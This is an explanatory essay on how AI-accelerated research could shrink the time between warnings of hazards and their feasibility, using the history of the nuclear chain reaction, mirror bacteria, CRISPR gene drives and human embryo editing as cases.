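# How AI-accelerated research shortens the time between foreseeing a hazard and being able to build it

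## What warning lead time means and what could shorten it

Scientists have sometimes described a dangerous technology years before anyone could build it. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction between atomic nuclei triggers the next, releasing enormous energy in total. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, counts five years from that idea to the discovery of fission (the splitting of a nucleus, which makes such a chain possible), nine to the first self-sustaining reaction, and twelve to the atomic bombings.

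In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* against ever building mirror bacteria (Stanford University, 2024). A **mirror bacterium** is a hypothetical bacterium built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Natural DNA is right-handed and natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids; a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Two of the researchers explained in Think Global Health that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it. The group judged the ability to make one "at least a decade away", according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

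Both warnings came years ahead of the technology, which in principle left time to argue, make rules or prepare defences. AI systems now do a growing part of scientific work. If they make research faster, the time between foreseeing a hazard and being able to build it may shrink. It is unclear how much it would shrink, and whether it would still be long enough for deliberation and law.

### The dates, and the condition for governance

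**Warning lead time** is the time between a hazard's warning date and its feasibility date. The **warning date** is when someone first states the specific hazard with reasons that experts could check, though wide attention may come years later. The **feasibility date** is when some actor could first build the hazardous thing, whether or not anyone does.

**Response time** also starts at the warning date and runs until a rule, norm or defence that would reduce the hazard is in force. One possible response is a **moratorium**, an agreed halt to a kind of work, usually until certain conditions are met. It can be voluntary or binding.

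Because both intervals start on the same day, comparing them is easy. Take an invented hazard:

**2030** warning → **2038** treaty in force → **2042** hazard feasible

Governance can be in place before a hazard can be built only if response time is shorter than lead time. With a lead time of twelve years and a response time of eight, the treaty is in place four years early. If faster research moves the feasibility date to 2036 and nothing else changes, lead time falls to six years and the same treaty is two years late.

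How much harm a late response causes depends on the hazard. As the two researchers in Think Global Health point out, chlorofluorocarbons had already made a hole in the ozone layer before policymakers limited them, but a late limit on a pollutant can still prevent further releases. A self-replicating organism may allow no such second chance. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They expect little from adaptive governance, in which rules tighten as signs of danger appear, because mirror life offers few reliable early signs. Safeguards against a hazard of that kind therefore need, almost without exception, to be in place before anyone can build it.

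The response time also depends on what counts as a response. In February 2025, two months after the *Science* article, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined its authors in stating that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The two contributors to Think Global Health knew of no one still working towards a mirror bacterium, so a voluntary norm took a few months at most. They thought self-restraint insufficient, because a norm among scientists does not stop a determined malicious actor, and they asked for durable policy. Binding law takes much longer. In July 2026 Kalra and colleagues were still advising the United States to start on legislation and treaties early and in parallel because these need long lead times.

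### Why both dates are hard to fix

Even for the chain reaction, the best-documented case, estimates of the lead time differ because writers who agree on the history choose different start and end events. Herbert Anderson, who helped build the first reactor, wrote that Szilard had invented the chain reaction eight years earlier, while Bernstein counts nine years. The Future of Life Institute, summarising a historical report on Szilard, counts eleven years, from a secret 1934 patent to the first nuclear weapon.

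A more serious difficulty is that others could hardly have evaluated Szilard's early idea as a warning. He knew of no element that would behave as his scheme required, his patent relied on particles that nobody had observed, and he asked the patent office to keep it secret. Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* recounts that the speech that set Szilard thinking was one in which Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, dismissed practical atomic energy. A physicist reading the patent in 1935 could reasonably have agreed with Rutherford. If a warning needs reasons that experts can check, there is a good case for dating this one to early 1939, when the discovery of fission became public. The first reactor ran on 2 December 1942, according to OSTI, the US government's office for scientific and technical information, so the lead time would be less than four years instead of nine.

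The mirror-bacteria warning has a firmer date because a technical report of almost 300 pages accompanied it. Some of the warning's 38 authors had spent years working towards mirror life before they concluded that nobody should make it, so something can be a publicly known research goal long before anyone describes it as a hazard.

The interval ends with a first demonstration, which may or may not be dangerous in itself. The 1942 reactor produced a controlled reaction, and a usable bomb took almost three more years and a vast industrial effort. With mirror bacteria, the first demonstration and the danger might arrive at nearly the same time. Biologists could try to make the first mirror bacterium safe by making it depend on nutrients found only in the laboratory, but according to an article in Think Global Health, someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove such safeguards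 once any mirror bacterium existed.

The feasibility date is defined as the date when the first actor, probably a large and well-funded laboratory, could build the hazard. Small groups might need many more years, and that later date may matter more for deliberate misuse.

Finally, nobody may notice when the feasibility date passes, because if a moratorium holds, no one builds the hazard and no event marks the day it became possible. Meanwhile, work on **precursors** can bring that date closer even if nobody pursues the hazard. A precursor is a material, tool or result that a hazard requires but is not itself the hazard. For example, chemists make mirror-image proteins because these may become useful drugs, and the 2024 warning supports continuing that work. Other biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary living cell from non-living parts, which could one day supply a blueprint for a mirror-image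 cell.

### Automated research and the speed-up factor

**Automated research** is research in which AI systems do most of the reasoning, coding, planning or laboratory work that people used to do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of arrangements for research on AI itself, from a scientist asking an AI system for hypotheses to teams of AI systems choosing the questions, designing and running the experiments, and analysing the results.

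Practice in late 2026 lies between those ends. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that one of its systems carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace.

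The **speed-up factor** is how many times faster a piece of work goes with AI than without it. If a ten-hour job takes two hours, the factor is five. The factor is meaningless unless the piece of work is specified, and writers often apply the factor for a small piece of work to a much larger one. In a July 2026 note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considered a report that Anthropic's code output had grown eightfold. In his model, very different situations could produce that figure. Coding might have become at least 23 times faster while extra code added little, so that researchers moved their time to other bottlenecks. Or coding might have sped up much less while extra code was very valuable. Others at METR disagree with the model, but even without it, an eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in research.

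People also choose different tasks when they have AI, which complicates estimates of how much it speeds up research. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that few would have bothered to make before. The estimated time savings would be large, but the project might be hardly any closer to completion. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, it asked mainly how much more value they created, rather than how long the same tasks would have taken by hand.

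How much AI shortens the warning lead time for a hazard depends on how much it speeds up the whole path from idea to working object. Some of that path is **non-compressible time**, which AI cannot shorten, such as the time it takes for cells to grow or a material to cure. Suppose a ten-year project includes four years of such waiting and AI does everything else ten times faster. The project still takes 4.6 years, so it is only slightly more than twice as fast overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore expect the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

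### Three effects of AI on the timeline

Faster research can move the feasibility date, the warning date and the date of the response. Discussions of AI and risk often combine these shifts, even though they have opposing effects. The table applies the shifts one at a time to the invented hazard above, and each row keeps the earlier changes.

| Change | Warning | Treaty in force | Hazard feasible | Result |
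|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2030 | 2038 | 2042 | 4 years to spare |
| Hazard feasible six years sooner | 2030 | 2038 | 2036 | 2 years late |
| Warning three years sooner | 2027 | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year to spare |
| Response takes five years instead of eight | 2027 | 2032 | 2036 | 4 years to spare |

**An earlier feasibility date** is the effect most people have in mind. Chan and colleagues write that automating AI research could bring destructive capabilities sooner, including some related to weapons of mass destruction. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the scale by imagining the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb test would then come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

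If everything ran ten times faster, including deliberation, events would happen in the same order and nothing would be lost. The problem in the thought experiment arises because some things, such as human deliberation, stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent case in which technology advances at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

An earlier warning date would restore some of the lost lead time. AI systems might work out the consequences of a line of research before people do, or connect results from fields whose specialists rarely read one another's work. Lead time stays the same if AI brings warning and feasibility forward by the same number of years, and shortens only if feasibility moves further.

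Warnings may not keep up with AI-accelerated research. Chan and colleagues point out that people may find the results of automated research harder to understand, and that companies may employ fewer human researchers. Szilard and the scientists who wrote the 2024 article saw where their own field was heading, and a laboratory with few such people has fewer who might raise an alarm. AI may also uncover hazards that nobody had imagined, and the system that finds such a hazard may find a way to build it in the same week.

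Secrecy is another obstacle, since a warning counts only if experts can check the reasons for it. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. Anyone who warns of a hazard faces a similar choice, because the details that would convince experts may also help someone build the hazard.

**A shorter response time** is the least certain of the three. Technical defences are products of research, so automating research could speed them up, and OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for pursuing automated research. Chan and colleagues add that better forecasting could help institutions adapt and that rapid progress might spur policymakers to act. But they also observe that understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years, and that people in a hurry may adopt restrictions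 that are too broad or unenforceable. Such restrictions would not count as a response under the definition above, which requires a response to reduce the hazard.

Laws and treaties also impose waiting periods that better analysis can't shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead. They suggest that this rule may be part of why a key meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. A legislature could shorten the notice period by changing the rule, but the people it protects would lose some of that protection.

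### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most of the available evidence bears on only one of these effects. In historical cases, both the warning and the ability to build the hazard lie in the past, so one can measure lead times and sometimes response times. But the older cases all come from research done by people, and they are a skewed sample. Measuring a lead time requires both a warning date and a feasibility date, which excludes dangers that nobody foresaw and dangers that nobody has managed to build.

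Formal models can show how a given speed-up would shorten lead time and which assumptions most affect the answer, but the modeller has to supply those assumptions. If the modeller guesses that four years of a ten-year lead time can't be shortened, the model will never give a lead time below four years, however large the speed-up.

Measurements of AI speed-ups could in principle settle such guesses, but so far they come largely from AI research and programming. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence on Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. These measurements are relevant to the feasibility date, but they are weak evidence about laboratory biology and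 don't show how fast a parliament can act.

AI systems already search for weaknesses in software security and cryptography, so these are the fields where one can observe all three effects in real cases. They are unusual, however, because the work needs little or no laboratory time and defenders can often distribute a repair over the internet. Their lead times and response times therefore don't carry over easily to hazards involving living organisms.

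For hazards that nobody can build yet, expert estimates are the only direct evidence of the feasibility date, and they are imprecise. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 30 years, the same range as the 2024 warning almost two years earlier. Such a range cannot show how far AI has moved the date unless the experts say how much help from AI they assumed.

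The main evidence on response time is how long past laws, treaties and moratoria took. People may not have needed all that time. A treaty may have taken ten years because the subject was difficult or because nobody was in a hurry.

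## The nine years between the idea of a chain reaction and the first reactor

Fission was discovered in December 1938, a little over five years after Szilard's idea and four years before the first reactor. Until then, nobody could have built a reactor, because nobody knew of a reaction that would run one. Researchers spent the next four years taking measurements, securing money and materials, and building the reactor. AI might have brought the discovery of fission forward by years, but it probably would have saved much less time on the work that followed.

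### 1933 to 1938: an idea without a material

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to atoms as a source of power was talking "moonshine". Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled reading about the speech in the newspapers and pondering it as he walked around London. As he crossed a street, he realized that a chain reaction would need an element that splits when it absorbs one neutron and releases two. Popular accounts date this to 12 September, but historians dispute the day. James Chadwick had identified the neutron only the year before. It has no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel it.

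Szilard's first candidate was beryllium. Published atomic masses implied that a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to fall apart, and he supposed that a neutron might trigger this. But the mass given for helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. Szilard then decided to test all ninety-two elements. He thought £2,000 would pay for the apparatus and for someone to do the boring work. He asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann to find the money, and Weizmann tried but failed.

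Szilard filed the first of several patent applications on 12 March 1934. To keep the one on chain reactions secret, he had to give it to the British government. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, the War Office refused it on 8 October 1935 and the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936. The patent became public only in September 1949.

Meanwhile physicists were splitting uranium without knowing it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium, then the heaviest known element, and detected several new kinds of radioactivity. The uranium seemed to be turning into even heavier elements. Between 1935 and 1938 chemists tried to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products, ten of them supposedly heavier than uranium (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking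 into large pieces, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a product they had taken for radium was barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Over Christmas Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split, and calculated that each split released about 200 million electron volts of energy, compared with a few million for ordinary radioactive decay. On 21 December, after ruling out another candidate, indium, Szilard had written to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. He cancelled that letter by telegram on 26 January 1939.

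### 1939 to 1942: measurement, money and graphite

Frisch detected the energetic fragments on 13 January 1939, and by 28 January laboratories in New York, Washington and Baltimore had detected them too. A chain reaction now depended on whether a splitting uranium nucleus also released neutrons, and how many. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and took it to Columbia University in New York, where he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon on 3 March. Fermi, who had moved to Columbia, and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris found them independently. Measurements that March and April gave an average of 2 or 3.5 neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5.

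A reactor running on natural uranium also needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so they split more uranium. The Columbia group tried water first. In July 1939 Szilard suggested graphite instead, based on his calculations, and within days he and Fermi each realized that separate layers of uranium would work better than an even mixture.

Then the work almost stopped. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, to alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of uranium bombs. It reached Roosevelt in October. A government committee met on 21 October and promised $6,000 for graphite and experiments, but the money did not arrive until the following spring. Szilard later called it incredible that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. In June 1940 the committee's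 chairman dissolved its scientific advisory group because, if the project failed, he did not want to explain to Congress why he had taken the advice of recent immigrants. Szilard thought the project lost another six months as a result.

A $40,000 contract restarted the work at Columbia in November 1940, and from then on its pace depended largely on materials. Impurities in graphite or uranium absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. According to Badash and colleagues, Fermi's group had to obtain both at a purity nobody had reached before, and it built dozens of experimental piles, first at Columbia and then at the University of Chicago. The Chicago pile sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

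### What AI might have shortened

To make the comparison fair, we assume that the physicists of 1933 had an AI system as capable as today's but trained only on the physics of their time. The table divides the 111 months between September 1933 and December 1942 by what mainly held up the work. The last column is a judgement, and the rest of this part gives the reasons for it.

| Period | Length | Main obstacle | Likely saving from AI |
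|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1933 to Dec 1938 | 63 months | Nobody had recognised fission | Up to four years |
| Dec 1938 to April 1939 | 4 months | Confirming fission, counting neutrons | Weeks |
| April 1939 to Nov 1940 | 19 months | Reactor design, money, official interest | Little |
| Nov 1940 to Dec 1942 | 25 months | Pure materials, trial piles, construction | Some months |

By the end of 1934, physicists had nearly everything they needed to discover fission, including Fermi's data and Noddack's hypothesis that the nucleus had split. Badash and colleagues add that nuclear masses were known well enough to show that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy, although nobody seems to have discussed it. An AI system asked for every possible explanation of Fermi's results might well have included a split nucleus. It could also have calculated how large a burst of energy to look for, which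 would have given experimenters a simple test. Frisch took about three weeks to go from the idea to the measurement.

Szilard's search of the elements might have succeeded too. In the summer of 1934, at a London hospital, he and T. A. Chalmers found that radium makes beryllium give off slow neutrons, the effect behind the neutron source he used in March 1939. Fission neutrons are fast, so an experimenter can tell them apart from those of the source. Zinn's detector came later, and the equipment of 1934 may not have been good enough, but the main obstacles were the lack of £2,000 and the indifference of other physicists. AI could have ranked the elements for testing, and it might have noticed that the published mass of helium was inconsistent with beryllium being stable, but it couldn't have supplied the radium. Szilard had named uranium and thorium as possible materials in his 1934 application,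 but Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that he had not yet tested uranium when he heard about fission.

It is less certain that AI would have saved the full four years, because some of the best physicists of the time reasoned their way to wrong answers. When Robert Oppenheimer heard about fission in Berkeley, he offered a proof that it was impossible, and he changed his mind only when he saw the pulses on an oscilloscope a few hours later. Frisch at first dismissed a chain reaction because he thought uranium deposits would not exist if one could happen. An AI system trained on the physics of 1934 would have learned the assumptions that misled Fermi, and it might have ranked a split nucleus near the bottom of a long list of explanations. Someone would still have had to choose that explanation from the list and test it.

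If AI had saved the four years and everything after fission had gone as it did, the reactor would have run at the end of 1938, about five years after the idea instead of nine. But governments would have had less reason to pay for the work before the war, so it might well have taken longer. An earlier start could also have favoured a different country. According to a Physics World profile, Szilard was later glad that he had not pursued the search in Britain, because Germany might then have had the bomb first.

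AI would have cut the warning time before the first reactor by almost half, counting from the idea of a chain reaction in 1933. It would not have changed the warning time counted from the news of fission, because the news and the reactor would both have come earlier by the same amount.

After the discovery of fission, AI would have had less research to speed up. The decisive measurements took only weeks, and the leading group found a workable reactor layout within days of turning to graphite. Waiting for officials took well over a year. An army representative at the October 1939 meeting told the physicists that morale, rather than weapons, wins wars, and a better calculation would hardly have changed his mind. The government could have ended that delay without AI by taking the idea seriously.

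AI might have identified the harmful impurities in the reactor materials sooner, and simulation could have replaced some of the trial piles. But workers would still have had to refine, machine and stack the uranium and graphite. Ord puts the uranium needed for a graphite reactor at about 50 tonnes, and the whole American programme used about 2,000 tonnes of graphite.

AI could have made a larger difference to the countries that were behind. British and German scientists both measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and rejected it as a moderator. The Americans later told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never found it and depended on heavy water, which was scarce. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures of uranium and moderator, which would not work without enriched uranium, until information from their spies corrected them in 1943. German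 researchers first tried a lattice of separate uranium pieces in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. A capable AI assistant would probably have caught several of these errors early. If every country had had one, the gap between the first country to build a reactor and the next might have shrunk by more time than AI saved the first.

### If the bomb is the endpoint

Counting to the first bomb test, in July 1945, adds more than two and a half years.

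| Counted from | To the first reactor | To the first bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea, September 1933 | 9 years 3 months | 11 years 10 months |
| News of fission, January 1939 | 3 years 11 months | 6 years 6 months |

The added years cost far more. Ord counts about $15 million of American spending up to September 1942, when the government made the bomb a top priority, and more than a hundred times as much over the next three years. He distinguishes "insight", sudden progress by very talented people, from "grind", steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. Scientific work made up only 8 percent of the cost, and about two-thirds went on building the facilities. On those figures, automating the research would have left most of the effort unchanged. Compressing the whole century tenfold, as in the thought experiment described earlier, would also require building the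 factories ten times faster.

Cost is a poor guide to time, however. Scientists cost little to employ, but no country could quickly find more of the best ones. The American programme overlooked for two years that a uranium bomb has to use fast neutrons, until British scientists pointed it out. The plutonium bomb needed precisely shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of metal, and Ord doubts that engineers could have managed this in time without three particular experts. AI that supplied more expertise of that kind might have saved months or years.

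Better ideas can also reduce the amount of construction. About 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget went to separating uranium-235, the rare form that a uranium bomb needs, from ordinary uranium. The Americans tried centrifuges for this and gave up on them. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes based on existing engineering, and these centrifuges were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. An AI system that found those changes in 1942 could have made much of the giant separation plant unnecessary. Construction time is therefore fixed only for a given design, and a forecast that assumes it can't be shortened may overestimate the lead time.

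Ord calls the war "something of a natural experiment" because all five major powers attempted a bomb. Comparing their programmes is more informative than studying a single success. All five could read about fission in 1939, but only the United States committed enough money and labour to finish during the war. However, the programmes started from one discovery and ran during one war, so they count as a single case for estimating how long foreseen hazards usually take. Still, the history shows that more research effort does not always shorten the wait. Leading laboratories in Berlin and Paris worked hard on uranium between 1935 and 1938, but for most of that time they were pursuing elements that were not there.

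### How people used the warning time

General warnings about atomic energy were thirty years old by 1933. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator. In 1927 the bishop of Ripon suggested, not very seriously, that physicists and chemists should stop work for ten years so that human relations could catch up. Neither man could describe a mechanism for releasing the energy, and most experts thought there wasn't one. After Rutherford's "moonshine" speech, several American scientists told reporters they agreed with him. Niels Bohr said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned, the more remote the goal seemed.

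The sceptics were right about the methods they had in mind. Particle accelerators used far more energy than they released, because only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. Rutherford was less sure in private. Around 1930 he mentioned to a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he told an audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities. But when Szilard proposed an early scheme for a chain reaction to him in person, the meeting went so badly that Szilard told a friend he had been "thrown out" of the office.

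Szilard tried to use the time to control dangerous results, proposing in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share them only among themselves. He expected colleagues to find action "premature" until it was "too late to take any action", and they did. Weart explains that they believed, correctly, that the proposed reaction wouldn't work, and suspected Szilard of wanting to make money from the patents. Many also thought secrecy harmed science.

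Fission made the proposal more urgent. On 2 February 1939, a month before anyone at Columbia had seen the neutrons released by fission, Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to withhold such results, and promised to cable if they agreed. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea and published its discovery of the neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March. Fermi disliked secrecy but had just agreed to delay the Columbia papers. Once the French results were out, he saw no point in waiting.

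Szilard and his friends tried once more on 31 March, when the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a scheme that protected scientists' claims to have been first. Authors would send their papers to journals, the journals would hold them back, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Joliot refused. He wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the subject. He also believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose known supporters were two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Publishing second could also have cost the team the money it wanted for nuclear power research. Even if he had agreed, papers circulating through four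 countries would probably have reached Germany.

The French published again on 22 April, this time giving the number of neutrons released per fission. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that Joliot's publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

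Secrecy took hold in 1940. That spring Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and Szilard asked him not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the physics department sided with Szilard. Szilard also persuaded the Princeton physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on what later became the plutonium bomb. According to Weart, the physicists' self-censorship was fairly complete a little over a year after the failed attempt of 1939. The response time was therefore shorter than the lead time, since a norm of secrecy was in force roughly eighteen months after the news of fission and more than two years before the reactor ran.

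The norm of secrecy aimed only to keep the technology from Germany, and many of the people who observed it were trying to build a reactor or a bomb themselves. MIRI judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, since the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The secrecy was also incomplete. Soviet physicists published a correct measurement of graphite in an American journal in 1940, though the Germans seem to have missed it. Ord adds that the secrecy itself led Soviet scientists to guess that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known names had disappeared from the journals.

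Nobody used these years to negotiate controls. Badash and colleagues find that in 1939 physicists knew a bomb might be possible but mostly thought building it would fall to the next generation, and few considered the consequences in depth. Szilard urged Washington to seek international control of atomic materials before the first bomb test, but no government proposed this until after the atomic bombings of Japan. An open proposal during the war would have risked revealing that a bomb was feasible. Ord ranks that fact among the most important secrets of all, because governments hesitated to spend so much on something that might not work. The Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as Hiroshima removed that doubt.

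## How long other foreseen hazards took to become buildable

The chain reaction took about nine years to go from idea to reactor, and biologists put mirror bacteria at least ten years away. Gene drives and heritable human genome editing help show whether a decade is normal. People had discussed both for years before a single laboratory tool, CRISPR, made them practical. The gap for gene drives was roughly twelve years counting from the early proposals and debates but less than one year from the best-known warnings, while the gaps for genome editing were roughly thirty years and less than three.

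### Gene drives

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A **gene drive** is a piece of DNA that reaches more than half of them, and sometimes nearly all. It carries the instructions for an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. When the cell repairs the cut, it copies the drive into the gap. This lets a drive spread through a wild population over many generations even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use drives against malaria mosquitoes, but a drive could also wipe out a species, and it would almost certainly cross borders.

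The biologist Austin Burt proposed building such drives in 2003. One design would disable a gene that animals need at least one working copy of, so a population would eventually crash or die out. Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014), in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, credit Burt with the first technical descriptions of drives of this kind. Experts could therefore check the hazard from 2003, although Burt was proposing a tool rather than warning of a danger.

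Progress then stalled because the enzymes that cut DNA were hard to redirect. Each natural enzyme recognises a particular stretch of DNA, and many laboratories spent more than a decade trying to change which stretch it cuts, with few successes. Researchers could make a drive spread only among laboratory mosquitoes and flies they had first engineered to contain the right cutting site. Two newer types of enzyme were easier to redirect, but repeated sequences made their genes unstable, and the drives built with them became less effective over time.

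CRISPR removed this obstacle. Bacteria use CRISPR to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and in 2012 biologists turned it into an editing tool. A short strand of RNA guides its cutting enzyme, Cas9, so a researcher can target a different gene by making a new strand instead of designing a new protein. In July 2014 Esvelt and colleagues argued that Cas9 would very probably make gene drives work in many species, and that any laboratory skilled in CRISPR could try to build one by putting Cas9 into Burt's design. They called the technology "currently theoretical" and asked for public discussion of how to use it responsibly.

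CRISPR gene drives were still theoretical when Esvelt's group published ideas for controlling and reversing them. Less than a year later, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier built one in fruit flies that passed on a pigmentation mutation 97 percent of the time. Critics objected that it had no safeguards, according to *Evolutionary biology and genetic techniques for insect control*. Its cutting and targeting instructions were inherited together, so nobody could have recalled it after an escape. By 20 May 2015, Port, Muschalik and Bullock (2015), in *Systematic Evaluation of Drosophila CRISPR Tools Reveals Safe and Robust Alternatives*, were already offering other researchers a safer way to do similar work.

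The fly experiment came about twelve years after Burt's proposal and at most ten months after the 2014 warning. Biologists were already editing human cells with CRISPR in 2013, so a good fly laboratory might have built a gene drive that year, before anyone had warned that CRISPR made it possible.

A dependable gene drive took longer to build. *Advancements and Future Prospects of CRISPR-Cas-Based Population Replacement Strategies* describes a trial in caged malaria mosquitoes in which the drive spread at first, then declined as resistant mutations appeared. By the 25th generation, fewer than 20 percent of the insects carried it. Another design, targeting a gene that females need to develop normally, spread to every mosquito in the cage within 12 generations.

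### Heritable human genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations inherit the change and any mistakes. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* traces the ethical debate back to arguments about eugenics in the 1950s. In the 1970s, new methods of cutting and joining DNA led scientists to imagine altering the genes of individuals, and in the 1980s bioethicists discussed heritable changes as a possible medical treatment. The 1980s are probably the best warning date, because by then people were arguing about a specific procedure. But as with Szilard's chain reaction, nobody yet knew how to do it reliably.

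In 2015, three years after CRISPR arrived, a Chinese group led by Junjiu Huang reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* recounts that a UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium that same year. In December an international summit in Washington concluded that going ahead would be "irresponsible" without more knowledge of the risks and "broad societal consensus", according to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after editing their CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV. *CRISPR-Cas systems* notes that China was among the many countries that prohibited such editing.

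Getting from the embryo paper to the births took three and a half years but no further invention as important as CRISPR. Researchers were still learning how to edit embryos safely, but many of those who could have tried a pregnancy chose not to. The feasibility date may therefore be as early as 2015, with restraint accounting for most of the delay after that. It could be earlier still, because specialist laboratories could already edit genomes with the redirectable enzymes that had proved too unstable for gene drives, and a determined group might have tried them on a human embryo. For embryos, CRISPR may mostly have made a rare skill cheaper and more common, rather than solving a technical problem as it did for gene drives.

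### One tool, two gaps

Roughly twelve years passed between Burt's proposal and the first gene drive in flies. Nine of those years came before CRISPR, and the remaining work took less than three. People had debated embryo editing for decades when CRISPR arrived, and researchers edited the first embryos three years later. Of the nine years between the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and the first one, more than five passed before the discovery of fission.

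In cases like these, how long a hazard has already gone unbuilt is a poor guide to how much longer it will take. A biologist reviewing gene drives in 2011 would have seen eight years of mostly failed attempts to redirect enzymes, and might reasonably have predicted another decade like it. The first CRISPR drive was built four years later. Someone who followed only mosquito genetics could easily have missed the signs, because CRISPR came out of research on how bacteria defend themselves.

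A general-purpose tool can also make several foreseen hazards buildable at once. In 2015, biologists used CRISPR to demonstrate a self-spreading gene drive in flies and to edit human embryos within months of each other, so government advisers on genetics had two newly practical technologies to consider.

It is therefore risky to estimate AI's effect by dividing the years that seem to remain by a speed-up factor. AI might save little time on the steps researchers already know about and still shorten the gap by years if it finds a missing tool sooner. Redirecting a cutting enzyme was a protein design problem, which researchers can partly tackle by computation, so a system good at protein design might have made gene drives practical before CRISPR existed. It would have helped less with the work in animals. Esvelt and colleagues expected that getting a drive to work in a new species would take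 months to years, depending on how quickly the species breeds. Better software would not shorten that breeding time, or the nine months of a human pregnancy.

### What the statistics on innovation measure

Three cases are too few for a meaningful average. Economists and medical researchers have measured much larger samples of useful inventions, and some of their averages are close to a decade. But their measurements start and end at different events, and much of the time they include has nothing to do with whether anyone could build the invention.

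The lag from a scientific result to its first use in an invention is the most technical of these, because someone has to work out what the result is good for. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, puts the average time between a scientific article and its first citation in a patent at 10 years. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses 20 years as a rule of thumb for the time from a basic discovery to its technological effect in a rich country, based on patent citations and on how long productivity takes to rise after research spending does. The lag is much longer when measured to a later endpoint. According to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), the median time from a scientific word's first appearance in a paper to its peak use in patents is almost 43 years.

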